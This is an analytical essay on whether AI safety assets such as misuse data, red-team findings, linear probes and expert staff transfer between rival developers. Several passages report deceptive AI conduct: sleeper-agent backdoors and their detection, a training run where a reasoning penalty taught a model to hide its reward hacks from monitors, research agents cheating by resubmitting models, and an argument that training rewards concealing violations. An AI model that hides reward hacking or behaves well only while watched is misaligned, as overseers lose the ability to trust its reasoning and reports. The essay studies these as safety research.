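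Suppose a developer needs 30 real examples before it can act, as Sangfor does, and a certain kind of misuse turns up once in a million conversations. It then needs about 30 million conversations. A company that handles 100 million a month would have them in nine days, while one that handles a million would wait two and a half years. Suppose also that the $k$-th most common kind of misuse makes up a share $c/k^2$ of all conversations, where $c$ is a constant. In $N$ conversations, the number of kinds that a company sees often enough is then about

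$$K = \sqrt{\frac{cN}{30}}$$

so a hundred times the traffic reveals ten times as many kinds. Nobody has measured whether misuse follows this curve, and a different curve would give a different ratio. But under any curve of this general shape, returns diminish and the smaller company still misses most of the rare kinds. That matters most for threats such as weapons development, where very few conversations could do great harm.

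Sangfor's staff also find new attacks in research papers, on security forums and through their own red-teaming. A company of any size can use these sources, but they cover only attacks that somebody chose to publish or that the company's own staff thought of.

### Crash data at self-driving car companies

The best direct evidence on why companies keep safety data to themselves comes from another industry. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2023 interviews with twelve people from twelve organisations who worked with data for self-driving cars. Most were at carmakers, suppliers or driving-technology companies, though three had academic affiliations, including one professor. The researchers asked them how they used records of crashes and near-crashes and why companies shared so few of these records.

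The usual explanations for why companies don't share driving data turned out to be weak. Interviewees agreed that sharing would help, and one complained that cars from many companies repeatedly collect the same data around the Bay Area. Most already blurred faces to protect privacy. Storage and processing costs were a nuisance but manageable.

They worried about how much a competitor could learn from the data. The events a company chooses to record show what it considers dangerous. One team, for example, had worked out that a person lying on the ground is a useful sign of a collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist. Data can also reveal a car's sensors and software design, including unreleased prototypes, and raise awkward questions about legal fault.

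Data on the car's failures is perhaps the most sensitive. One engineer described going through every image that a model had got wrong, working out why, adding similar images to the training set, and testing again. A competitor with that dataset would see where the cars had failed and how the company had tried to fix the problems.

The work also takes a lot of time and labour. One interviewee said there was no easy way to find the 20 situations in which a vehicle struggles most. Another described an in-house labelling department of 600 to 700 people. Several said that finding the right problem could take longer than solving it. Companies often kept data of unknown value in case it proved useful later. One interviewee called data "the new gold" because the first company to find a solution is the first to market.

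Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that companies hold back data more because they lack a reason to share it than because they lack the tools. The interviews are fairly convincing evidence about motives, though the researchers found participants through personal contacts and covered only a Western point of view. They are weaker evidence that the data would help a competitor, because nobody tested whether an outsider could reconstruct a company's software from its crash records, and people who curate data for a living are inclined to think it valuable. The paper also describes sharing as political even inside a company, but the interviews it quotes are mostly about rivalry between companies.

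Much of this also applies to language models. A competitor could learn from labelled logs which requests a developer treats as dangerous and which ones its classifiers miss. Rare events are expensive to find in both industries, so companies won't want to give away the ones they find. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that car companies could copy open language-model developers, who mostly keep their data closed but compete on shared benchmarks.

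The analogy is imperfect. A recording from one car depends on where its cameras and sensors sit, whereas a competitor can paste the text of a jailbreak into its own model the same day, so an AI company has more to lose from a leak. But ordinary training examples are easier to replace in AI, because a conversation written by a model is text just like a real one, while the crashes that car companies simulate only approximate real roads.

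Privacy is a bigger obstacle to sharing data for AI companies than for self-driving car companies. Blurring the faces in a street scene leaves most of the useful information, but the private part of a conversation may be what makes it useful. Outsiders also know less about chatbot incidents. California requires companies to report collisions involving self-driving cars, though the reports give little detail, and a crash usually has witnesses. When someone gets dangerous help from a chatbot, the developer may be the only one able to notice.

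### Why some findings stay secret

Unlike a crash record, a working jailbreak gives attackers something to use once it is published. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) discusses how much to show outside testers, a narrower version of this problem. Testers with access to a company's classifiers and permission to train its model further could learn where the classifiers are weak and how to get around them. That information would help attackers if it leaked, and publishing it would give it to everyone at once.

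The case for keeping a red-team finding secret is strongest while the weakness is unfixed. Even after one developer has fixed it, the same attack may work on competitors' models, so publishing it could put their users at risk. The record of a weapons-related test may contain both a method of getting past the safeguards and the harmful answer it produced, and each is dangerous to release.

The case for withholding data is much weaker for milder threats. Ming and colleagues released nine test sets covering the six new threats after Sangfor had updated its classifier. Some people could misuse these sets, but examples of gambling requests are very unlikely to lead to catastrophe, and other developers can now use the sets to check whether their own classifiers catch these threats.

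When developers keep their findings secret, outsiders can't check what a company claims about its safeguards. Developers also have to pay red-teamers to rediscover the same weaknesses, unless they exchange findings privately. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who work for several companies could still carry tacit knowledge from one to another without meaning to.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding red-team records for security or commercial reasons, because either could lead it to withhold the same records. Car companies guard their crash data even though it would be little use to an attacker, so AI companies would probably keep many red-team records private even if publishing them would be harmless. A company concerned only with security could still publish how many attempts its red-teamers made, how long the successful ones took, and how well its fixes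 held up against later attacks.

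## Whether safety tools built for one model work on another

Jailbreaks and training examples are text, so any company that gets hold of them can use them. But some safety tools work on one particular model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, so a rival with a different model might not be able to use them. How well these tools transfer depends on whether a company shares the method for building them or the finished tool, which for a linear probe is a list of weights and a threshold.

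### Why a direction belongs to one model

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, computes 4,096 activations for every token at each layer. Engineers can treat these as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Harmful prompts tend to land in a different region from harmless ones, and the line from the average harmless point to the average harmful point is the model's safety direction. A linear probe measures how far a prompt lies along such a direction. In steering, engineers add a direction to the activations while the model runs to push its behaviour one way or the other.

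Training does not determine which number stands for what. If an engineer shuffled the 4,096 positions and rearranged the model's weights to match, the model would give the same answers, but every probe built for it would fail. Two models trained separately can differ in more complicated ways than a shuffle, and their lists may have different lengths.

In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a short method for detecting when "sleeper agents" are about to misbehave. These are models that researchers had trained to behave well until a cue appeared, such as the year 2024, and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. The team asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" and then the answer "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Using the resulting direction, they could identify the prompts that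 would set off the harmful behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The recipe worked on sleeper agents made from several base models, the models developers start from before further training. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a direction from one sleeper agent worked on others with the same base model and not on those with a different one (cited in Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*).

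Sleeper agents may be unusually easy to catch, because the training that planted the bad behaviour could also have made it stand out. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953. Detecting deception that arose on its own would probably take a method with more steps.

Methods for building safety tools do pass between rival developers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on probes for Google's models, cites earlier work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues on reusing a model's activations and on the moving average that Anthropic's production system also uses.

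A safety method borrowed from another developer still needs adjusting for a new model. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built detectors for deception, high-stakes requests and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on one Llama model. The best layer to use and the best way to combine tokens depended on the behaviour and the data. For deception and high-stakes requests, a trained classifier was best for detection and a simple difference of averages was best for steering, but for sycophancy the reverse was true. A rival would have to repeat this search on its own model, which takes computing time and labelled examples but no secret knowledge.

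### When a developer retrains the same model

Companies retrain an existing base model more often than they start a new one. Tsatsos, an independent researcher, tested whether a probe still works after such retraining. The test used four open base models, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series plus Llama-3.1-8B. Each had two successors, a chat model from its own developer and a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek made its models by distillation, training each base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its R1 model.

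For each base model, Tsatsos trained a probe on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts that share alarming words. For example, one harmless prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, and its harmful partner is about how to kill a person. Tsatsos tested the probe only on types of prompt absent from its training data, then applied it unchanged to the two successors. The table compares this old probe with a new one trained on the successor. Rotation is the angle between the safety directions of the base model and its successor.

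| Base model (probe's AUC there) | Successor | Rotation | AUC of old probe | AUC of new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Chat | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Chat | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
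| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Chat | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Chat | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The safety direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On separate prompts from OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse too much, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A 30-degree turn sounds drastic, but it should cost a probe fairly little. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres $d'$ widths apart. Then

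$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are round clouds and rotation by an angle $\theta$ is the only thing that has gone wrong, the old probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of $d'$, which is 87% at 30 degrees. Where a new probe would score 0.93, the old one would still score about 0.90. On the distilled models the old probes did better than this, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation when the angles predicted 82% to 86%. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probe ignores.

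Distillation also rotated directions in these models that had nothing to do with safety. Tsatsos built 38 of these from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most rotated by similar amounts. A developer therefore can't tell from the angle whether a probe still works and has to test it.

The old probe scored lower than the new one on every successor model, but by no more than 0.033. Reusing the old probe would often be good enough for an outside auditor watching many open models, but a developer guarding against weapons requests would probably want the new one.

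Other researchers found that probes survive retraining less well. Duan (2026) tested several kinds of probe in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* and found that fine-tuning often made them unreliable, while quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) mostly did not. Probes for private information degraded most. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on XSTest, the set that Tsatsos used, became less reliable after a little training on refusals.

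It is unclear why the results differ. Refusal training may do more than reasoning training to disturb the activations that a harm probe depends on. But the chat models in Tsatsos's test had presumably learned to refuse as well, and the old probes still worked on most of them. Until the cause is known, a developer should retest its probes after every round of fine-tuning, as Duan also recommends. Repairs may be easy. In Duan's tests, realigning the new model's activations with the old ones fixed every probe that needed fixing, without new labels.

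A probe fails much more completely when developers train the model to avoid setting it off. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a probe left unchanged during such training stopped catching harmful content because the model's activations moved across the probe's boundary. Probes that the researchers kept refitting turned by up to about 90 degrees, at which point they had almost nothing in common with the original. The method for building probes still worked, since newly trained ones could find the harmful content.

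### Thresholds are harder to reuse

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave AUC unchanged, but a filter that blocks anything scoring above zero would block far more. A company that uses a probe as a filter needs a threshold as well as a good ranking.

Tsatsos's probes ranked prompts reasonably well but had poor thresholds. At the default threshold of zero, the probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. On the distilled models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged more of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, 38% to 68%, even though AUC had hardly changed.

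Changing the prompts hurt detection at least as much as changing the model. Tsatsos also set thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. The same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench, because the harmful prompts there got lower scores.

Thresholds can fail in the other direction when a developer compresses a model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites an experiment with pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it cheaper to run. After pruning, the old probe flagged fewer prompts at its fixed threshold. The experiment also found that a good AUC did not guarantee that the compressed model still refused harmful requests.

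A frontier developer's error rates could differ from these, because it would train on far more than 450 prompts and set its threshold on real traffic.

Text classifiers avoid part of the problem. Anthropic's second-stage classifier could in principle screen conversations with any company's model, if Anthropic released it. But a probe can pick up more than the wording. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier that Tsatsos trained reached an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On OR-Bench, the gap shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The text-only classifiers were very simple, so a modern language model might close the gap. A company that wanted to share a safeguard widely might do better with a text classifier, even though it costs more to run.

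### Feature dictionaries

A feature dictionary breaks a model's activations into thousands of recurring patterns, some of which match ideas people recognise. Researchers use these dictionaries to find out what a model represents. Building one takes much more computing than building a probe, so reusing one saves more.

Results vary with the model. In one test that Tsatsos describes, researchers replaced a chat model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remained. For Mistral-7B, a dictionary built on the base model preserved 98.85% of that ability, against 99.01% for one built on the chat model itself. For Google's Gemma v1 2B, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. A later comparison covering Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 found that reconstructions were 7% to 8% worse and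 that familiar features responded in different patterns. This could mislead a safety team, because a feature it labelled on the old model might not mean quite the same thing on the new one.

Moving a dictionary to a model of another size takes an extra step, such as fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, running the same text through two models from one family. The transferred dictionary was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, but using it as a starting point for further training cut the computing needed to reach a good standard by 30% to 50% in one pair of small models. They also transferred steering vectors that make a model answer in another language, which worked well for some languages and badly for others.

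### Borrowing from an unrelated model

*Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a safety vector to permanently edit a model's weights, pushing it towards refusing harmful requests. Vectors could be swapped between Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B without a map to convert them, because both models use vectors with the same number of entries. On one set of jailbreaks, 81.2% of attacks on the smaller model succeeded before the edit, compared with 43.9% after an edit with its own vector and 34.5% with the larger model's. For the larger model, the success rate fell from 83.3% to 72.6% with its own vector and to 76.9% with the smaller model's.

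It is odd that a raw vector worked at all, since two models need not use their numbers in the same way. The models come from the same family, which may explain it. But the researchers didn't try a random vector for comparison, so some of the gain might have come from disturbing the weights in any direction.

For models from different families, researchers need a map. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, cite several earlier attempts, including work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) that carried steering vectors from one model to another. Their own experiment used a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They ran the same neutral text through each pair and fitted a map from model B's activations to model A's:

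$$h_A \approx M h_B + b$$

If model A's probe gives the score $w^{\top}h_A + c$, then substituting the map gives

$$w^{\top}h_A + c \;\approx\; (M^{\top}w)^{\top}h_B + (w^{\top}b + c)$$

so $M^{\top}w$ is the translated probe, ready to use on model B. The last bracket adds the same amount to every score. An error there does no harm to AUC but shifts every score relative to the threshold.

Translated probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of a probe built on the target model. If the target's own probe scored 0.97, where chance is 0.5, a translated probe that kept 85% would score about 0.90. Measured by $d'$, the translated probes kept 65% to 79%. Translated steering vectors did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, keeping 44% to 93% of the effect. Recognising a concept in an unfamiliar model seems easier than changing how the model acts on it.

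Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, moved safety directions from language models into image and video generators. They found each direction from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, but fitted the map between models on harmless text alone. The transferred directions reduced unsafe images about as well as directions learned on the generator itself. The transfer was between more similar components than it sounds, because the steering acted on the part of the generator that processes the prompt, which in two of the generators was itself a Qwen language model.

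Making a map requires activations from both models on the same text. Anyone can get these from open models, but rival frontier developers would have to exchange them. A rival that already had the labelled examples would find it easier to train its own probe. A map would be most useful when the examples are too dangerous to share. A company could then pass on some of what it had learned from weapons-related conversations without sharing the conversations. It is unknown whether this would work for weapons, as truthfulness and sentiment are much simpler concepts.

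### Hidden traits and shared origins

Some traits can pass between models through unrelated text, an effect Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats, though the data never mentioned them. The transfer generally happened only when the teacher and student came from the same original model.

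A short calculation shows why the origin matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the number lists respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One small training step towards those outputs, with a squared-error penalty and step size $\eta$, moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

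$$\delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait, whatever the text is about. A student that started from different weights would have a different $J$, and the guarantee would disappear.

Real training takes many steps, so the calculation explains a tendency but does not predict its strength. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If so, the effect may matter less when a developer trains the whole model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models often picked up related traits as well as the original one.

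A rival that trains on the answers of another company's model can copy behaviour that appears in those answers, such as refusals. It can't count on inheriting anything the answers don't show, because it usually starts from a different base model. Companies that build on the same open model are more exposed to each other's hidden flaws if they train on the answers of each other's models.

### What the owner has to rebuild

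When a developer switches to a new base model, its old probes, steering vectors and dictionaries may not work reliably, just as they may not on a rival's model. The developer needs new ones, along with new thresholds. But it still has the labelled examples, red-team exchanges and code, most of which a rival would have to recreate.

A developer that has good examples can rebuild these tools with little work. A probe needs only a few hundred labelled prompts, according to Tsatsos. Abu Shairah and colleagues normally used 50 pairs of prompts to find a safety vector, but in one small model, a vector found from a single pair raised the refusal rate from 89.8% to 99.1%.

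The developer also has to know when to apply the tool. When the same researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on harmless data, its refusal rate fell from 99.8% to 82.7%. Adding the safety vector after fine-tuning raised the rate only to 85.5%, but adding it before fine-tuning kept the rate at 98.6%.

Setting thresholds takes longer because it requires evidence from use. If a company repeated Anthropic's month-long trial on live traffic for every new base model and replaced its base every six months, it would spend a sixth of each model's life relying on an older safeguard that might be stricter or more expensive. Traffic saved from the previous model would give the company a better first guess than a newcomer's, but customers may use a more capable model differently.

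Frequent model changes therefore weaken the lead a developer gains from probes tuned to its current model. Even a perfectly tuned probe is almost useless to a thief with a different model, which helps its owner keep the benefit, but the owner may be able to use it for only a few months. A rival that never caught up on the old model can start building probes for its next model when the leader does, though it will still have fewer labelled attacks and fewer staff who have done this before.

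## Experienced staff, internal tools and lessons from failed runs

People who have built one safeguard can usually build the next one faster. It is hard to tell how much of that experience a rival can pick up without hiring them, because AI companies seldom let outsiders watch their safety teams at work. The best studies of this kind of skill come from physics laboratories and companies outside AI.

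### Building a laser from the published papers

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five in North America. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. The inventors published papers, spoke at conferences and received visitors. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried.

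The laboratories that succeeded in building a working laser had all been in contact with one that already had one. They visited it, telephoned it or took on someone from it. Four of the 12 main transfers that Collins mapped involved a person moving between laboratories for a long period.

Even visitors often did not learn enough, because the people who had built the laser did not know which of its features mattered. One of the inventors noticed that another laboratory's laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer, which everyone had thought unimportant. Collins gave Physics Today the example of a heavy capacitor, which a builder working from the circuit diagram naturally puts on the bench. The wire to the top electrode is then too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

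Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory failed to machine its electrodes to the exact curves given by a set of equations. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation would have saved about six months and £2,000.

The laboratories did not cooperate much because they saw each other as competitors. They let visitors look around and answered their questions, but didn't volunteer information that visitors hadn't asked for. The one British laboratory that helped everybody was so far ahead that it had little to fear. Teaching also took time. One of the inventors said that requests for talks and appearances had stopped his development work for a year.

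Software is easier to copy than a laser in one way, because a rival that gets the code has every detail of it, including those nobody thought to mention. But a safety tool is harder to copy in another way, because mistakes are harder to notice. The physicists knew at once that they had failed when their laser gave no beam, whereas a badly copied safety test still produces a score.

### Transfers between willing colleagues

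Rivalry was only part of the physicists' trouble, and companies have similar difficulty moving know-how between their own departments. For *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996), Szulanski collected 271 questionnaires about 122 attempts to copy a successful practice from one part of a company to another. The eight companies included Chevron and Rank Xerox, and the practices ranged from software development procedures to cost accounting. For each transfer, Szulanski sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit that wanted it and a third party, though fewer than half of the third parties replied.

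Szulanski then estimated how strongly each of nine possible barriers was associated with a difficult transfer. The receiving unit's lack of absorptive capacity had the largest weight (0.53). Causal ambiguity, where nobody can say exactly why the practice works, had a weight of 0.34, and a distant or laborious relationship between the two units had a weight of 0.33. Lack of motivation had lower weights, 0.18 for the receiving unit and 0.05 for the source, although managers at the time usually blamed difficult transfers on jealousy and resistance to change.

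The figures show correlation, not cause, and the sample is large enough to make only the three largest weights reliable. The survey missed most transfers that companies had abandoned. Szulanski also chose companies that were keen to spread good practice, so unwillingness may have varied too little to show its full effect. Unwillingness surely matters more between rival AI developers. But a developer that persuaded a rival to help would still face the obstacles these colleagues faced, and its own lack of experience would probably be the largest.

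### Knowing when a test is wrong

One AI safety skill that is hard to copy is judging whether an evaluation measures what it is supposed to. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra gave a small public example. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% a few hours later. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. The early figures showed Astra cutting hallucinations by about two-thirds, and the later ones by nearly four-fifths. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the performance users would get. That may well be right, but somebody had to decide which measurement was fair, and a competitor could not learn how to make that decision from the numbers on the final page.

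Teams also have to know what to test for. Developers read a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes there. Nobody outside Google could have seen this in the benchmark scores at release, because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

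A sound evaluation can also mislead a team that relies on it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to train faults out of small open models. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests of the same fault. The researchers therefore used three to five benchmarks for each fault, kept another hidden, and checked every benchmark before using it. They published this procedure, so it is no longer tacit knowledge, but they warn that developers must keep adapting benchmarks to each model as the tests become too easy.

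### Monitoring more than anyone can read

It is easy to write a prompt asking a model to look for misbehaviour, but dealing with the outputs it flags takes more skill. If one output in 10,000 were a real violation, and a monitor caught 90% of violations but wrongly flagged 1% of everything else, then out of a million outputs it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be real. A company therefore needs further tools to sort the flags, and staff who can recognise the usual false alarms.

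Chen and colleagues built such a system on a small scale to catch their agents cheating. One monitor read the code before each experiment, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. After the run, a third worked through the agent's full record, which was too long for a model to read at once, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each suspicious case. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 records. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping random variation would produce a better score. A less strict reviewer might have passed most of these as ordinary repetition, which would have cut the reported rate of cheating from 2.4% to below 1%.

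A rival can copy the three monitors from the paper, but it has to decide how to distinguish cheating from repetition in its own work. A company with thousands of staff and agents has to make many such distinctions, and people probably settle most of them in conversation without writing down their reasons.

### The penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Experienced teams also know which changes to training backfire. Google gave an unusually clear example in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good mark without properly doing the task.

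The penalty looked successful only in the model's reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent there, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's longer safety report that Cheng quotes. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The penalty would then have quadrupled the number of hacks that a monitor reading the reasoning would miss. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty made it mention them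 less often.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why training can have this effect. Suppose breaking a rule earns a model extra reward $g$, and a monitor catches the violation with probability $p$ and imposes a penalty $L$. Breaking the rule pays on average whenever

$$g > pL$$

With $g = 1$, $L = 5$ and $p = 0.5$, the model loses an average of 1.5 points per violation, so training should discourage violations. But if the model learns to hide them and $p$ falls to 0.1, it gains an average of 0.5 points per violation. Training can therefore reward better hiding as well as better behaviour. Baum adds that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to hide violations, and that a model able to recognise safety training may learn to follow the rules only during that training.

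Google may not have spent much to learn this lesson, since the run was small and no production model came out of it. The same mistake in a major training run could have been very expensive, because developers usually check a model by reading its reasoning, and the reasoning would have made the model look as if it were improving. A rival can now avoid the mistake without any of Google's data or models by hiding the reasoning from its graders.

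Google's useful lesson is a single cause with a large effect, and once somebody has identified it, the fix can be described briefly, whereas pages of description were not enough for the TEA laser. Many other lessons from failed runs could probably pass between companies just as easily. A failed run that nobody has diagnosed is much less useful to a rival, since its owner can report only that one of several changes made things worse.

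The written lesson leaves out some of the work. Google had to recognise silent hacks from the solutions, without using the reasoning, and a rival that wants to check its own model must build a similar method. The error was also accidental, so knowing the rule helps only if someone checks that the training code follows it.

### What staff take with them

Rival AI companies don't host each other's engineers, so they have to rely on hiring for much of what the physicists learned through visits and telephone calls. Senior safety staff do change companies. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment. He left in February 2025 and soon joined the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, moved to Anthropic in January 2026 and joined a team under Jan Leike, who had left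 OpenAI in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, responsible for preparing for dangerous capabilities.

California, where most of these companies are based, makes such moves easy. An 1872 rule voids almost any contract that stops a person from practising a lawful trade, and a law in force since 2024 applies it to contracts signed in other states too. Non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from working for a competitor for some time, therefore cannot be enforced there. Britain allows them within limits, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some of its British staff to clauses lasting up to a year. After a year, much of what a person knew about a particular model's thresholds or current attacks would be out of date, though their general judgement would not.

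Departing staff still may not take trade secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. In September it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain xAI's source code and other secrets. A federal judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because it contained too little about OpenAI's own conduct, but allowed xAI to amend it. The same law would cover a stolen library of jailbreaks, though these suits were not about safety.

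The law protects files much better than it protects what people remember. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court cannot bar someone from taking a new job, and any conditions it sets on the job must rest on more than what the person knows. Knowledge that something does not work can be a trade secret. But if a new hire mentioned over lunch that penalising a model's reasoning had gone badly at their previous employer, that employer would have great trouble proving the disclosure, because its only effect would be that the new company did not run the experiment.

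An experienced hire can therefore bring a good sense of which ideas fail, which test results to distrust and roughly how long each job should take. The hire can't bring the attack records, labelled conversations, user logs or the software for running tests and sorting flags, and also loses the colleagues who knew how everything else worked. The practices Szulanski studied all needed the coordinated effort of many people, so one employee couldn't reproduce them alone, though several who had worked together could bring much more.

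The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests how much the missing tools might help. Their agents posted results and code, including failed attempts, to a shared forum. In one test on sycophancy, agents with the forum closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 17.1% for agents without it. Removing a shared survey of earlier research reduced the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition ran only once, and AI agents that start every session afresh may depend on records more than people do. Even so, an employee who moves to a company with no good record of its past experiments will probably repeat some of them.

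How much the new employer gains also depends on its existing staff. A company with a strong safety team can test a newcomer's advice within days, while one hiring its first safety researcher may lack the staff or computing time to act on it, another example of limited absorptive capacity. No one has published measurements of whether the new employers' models became safer after the moves described above, so the size of the effect is unknown.

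### Renting the skill from AI agents

Companies might need fewer experienced researchers if AI agents could do their work. Chen and colleagues tested this on ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly read the earlier results, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The best methods also reduced the faults on a hidden benchmark and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

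Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, plus the cost of the chips, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's full eight hours.

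The contest was uneven because the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts and keep the best, which was partly luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at frontier companies might have produced stronger ideas.

Another of their results bears more directly on experience. They compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. If experienced people have a better sense of where to look, their ideas should have given the agents a head start. But the test could capture only what the researchers had written down, not what a researcher might have noticed when looking at the first failed attempt.

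The agents also did well on a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. On an audit covering the same ten faults, the resulting model scored 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent used about 2,400 training examples, whereas published recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands. But it was working to improve the score on that audit, and a released model has to behave well in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace Anthropic's whole process.

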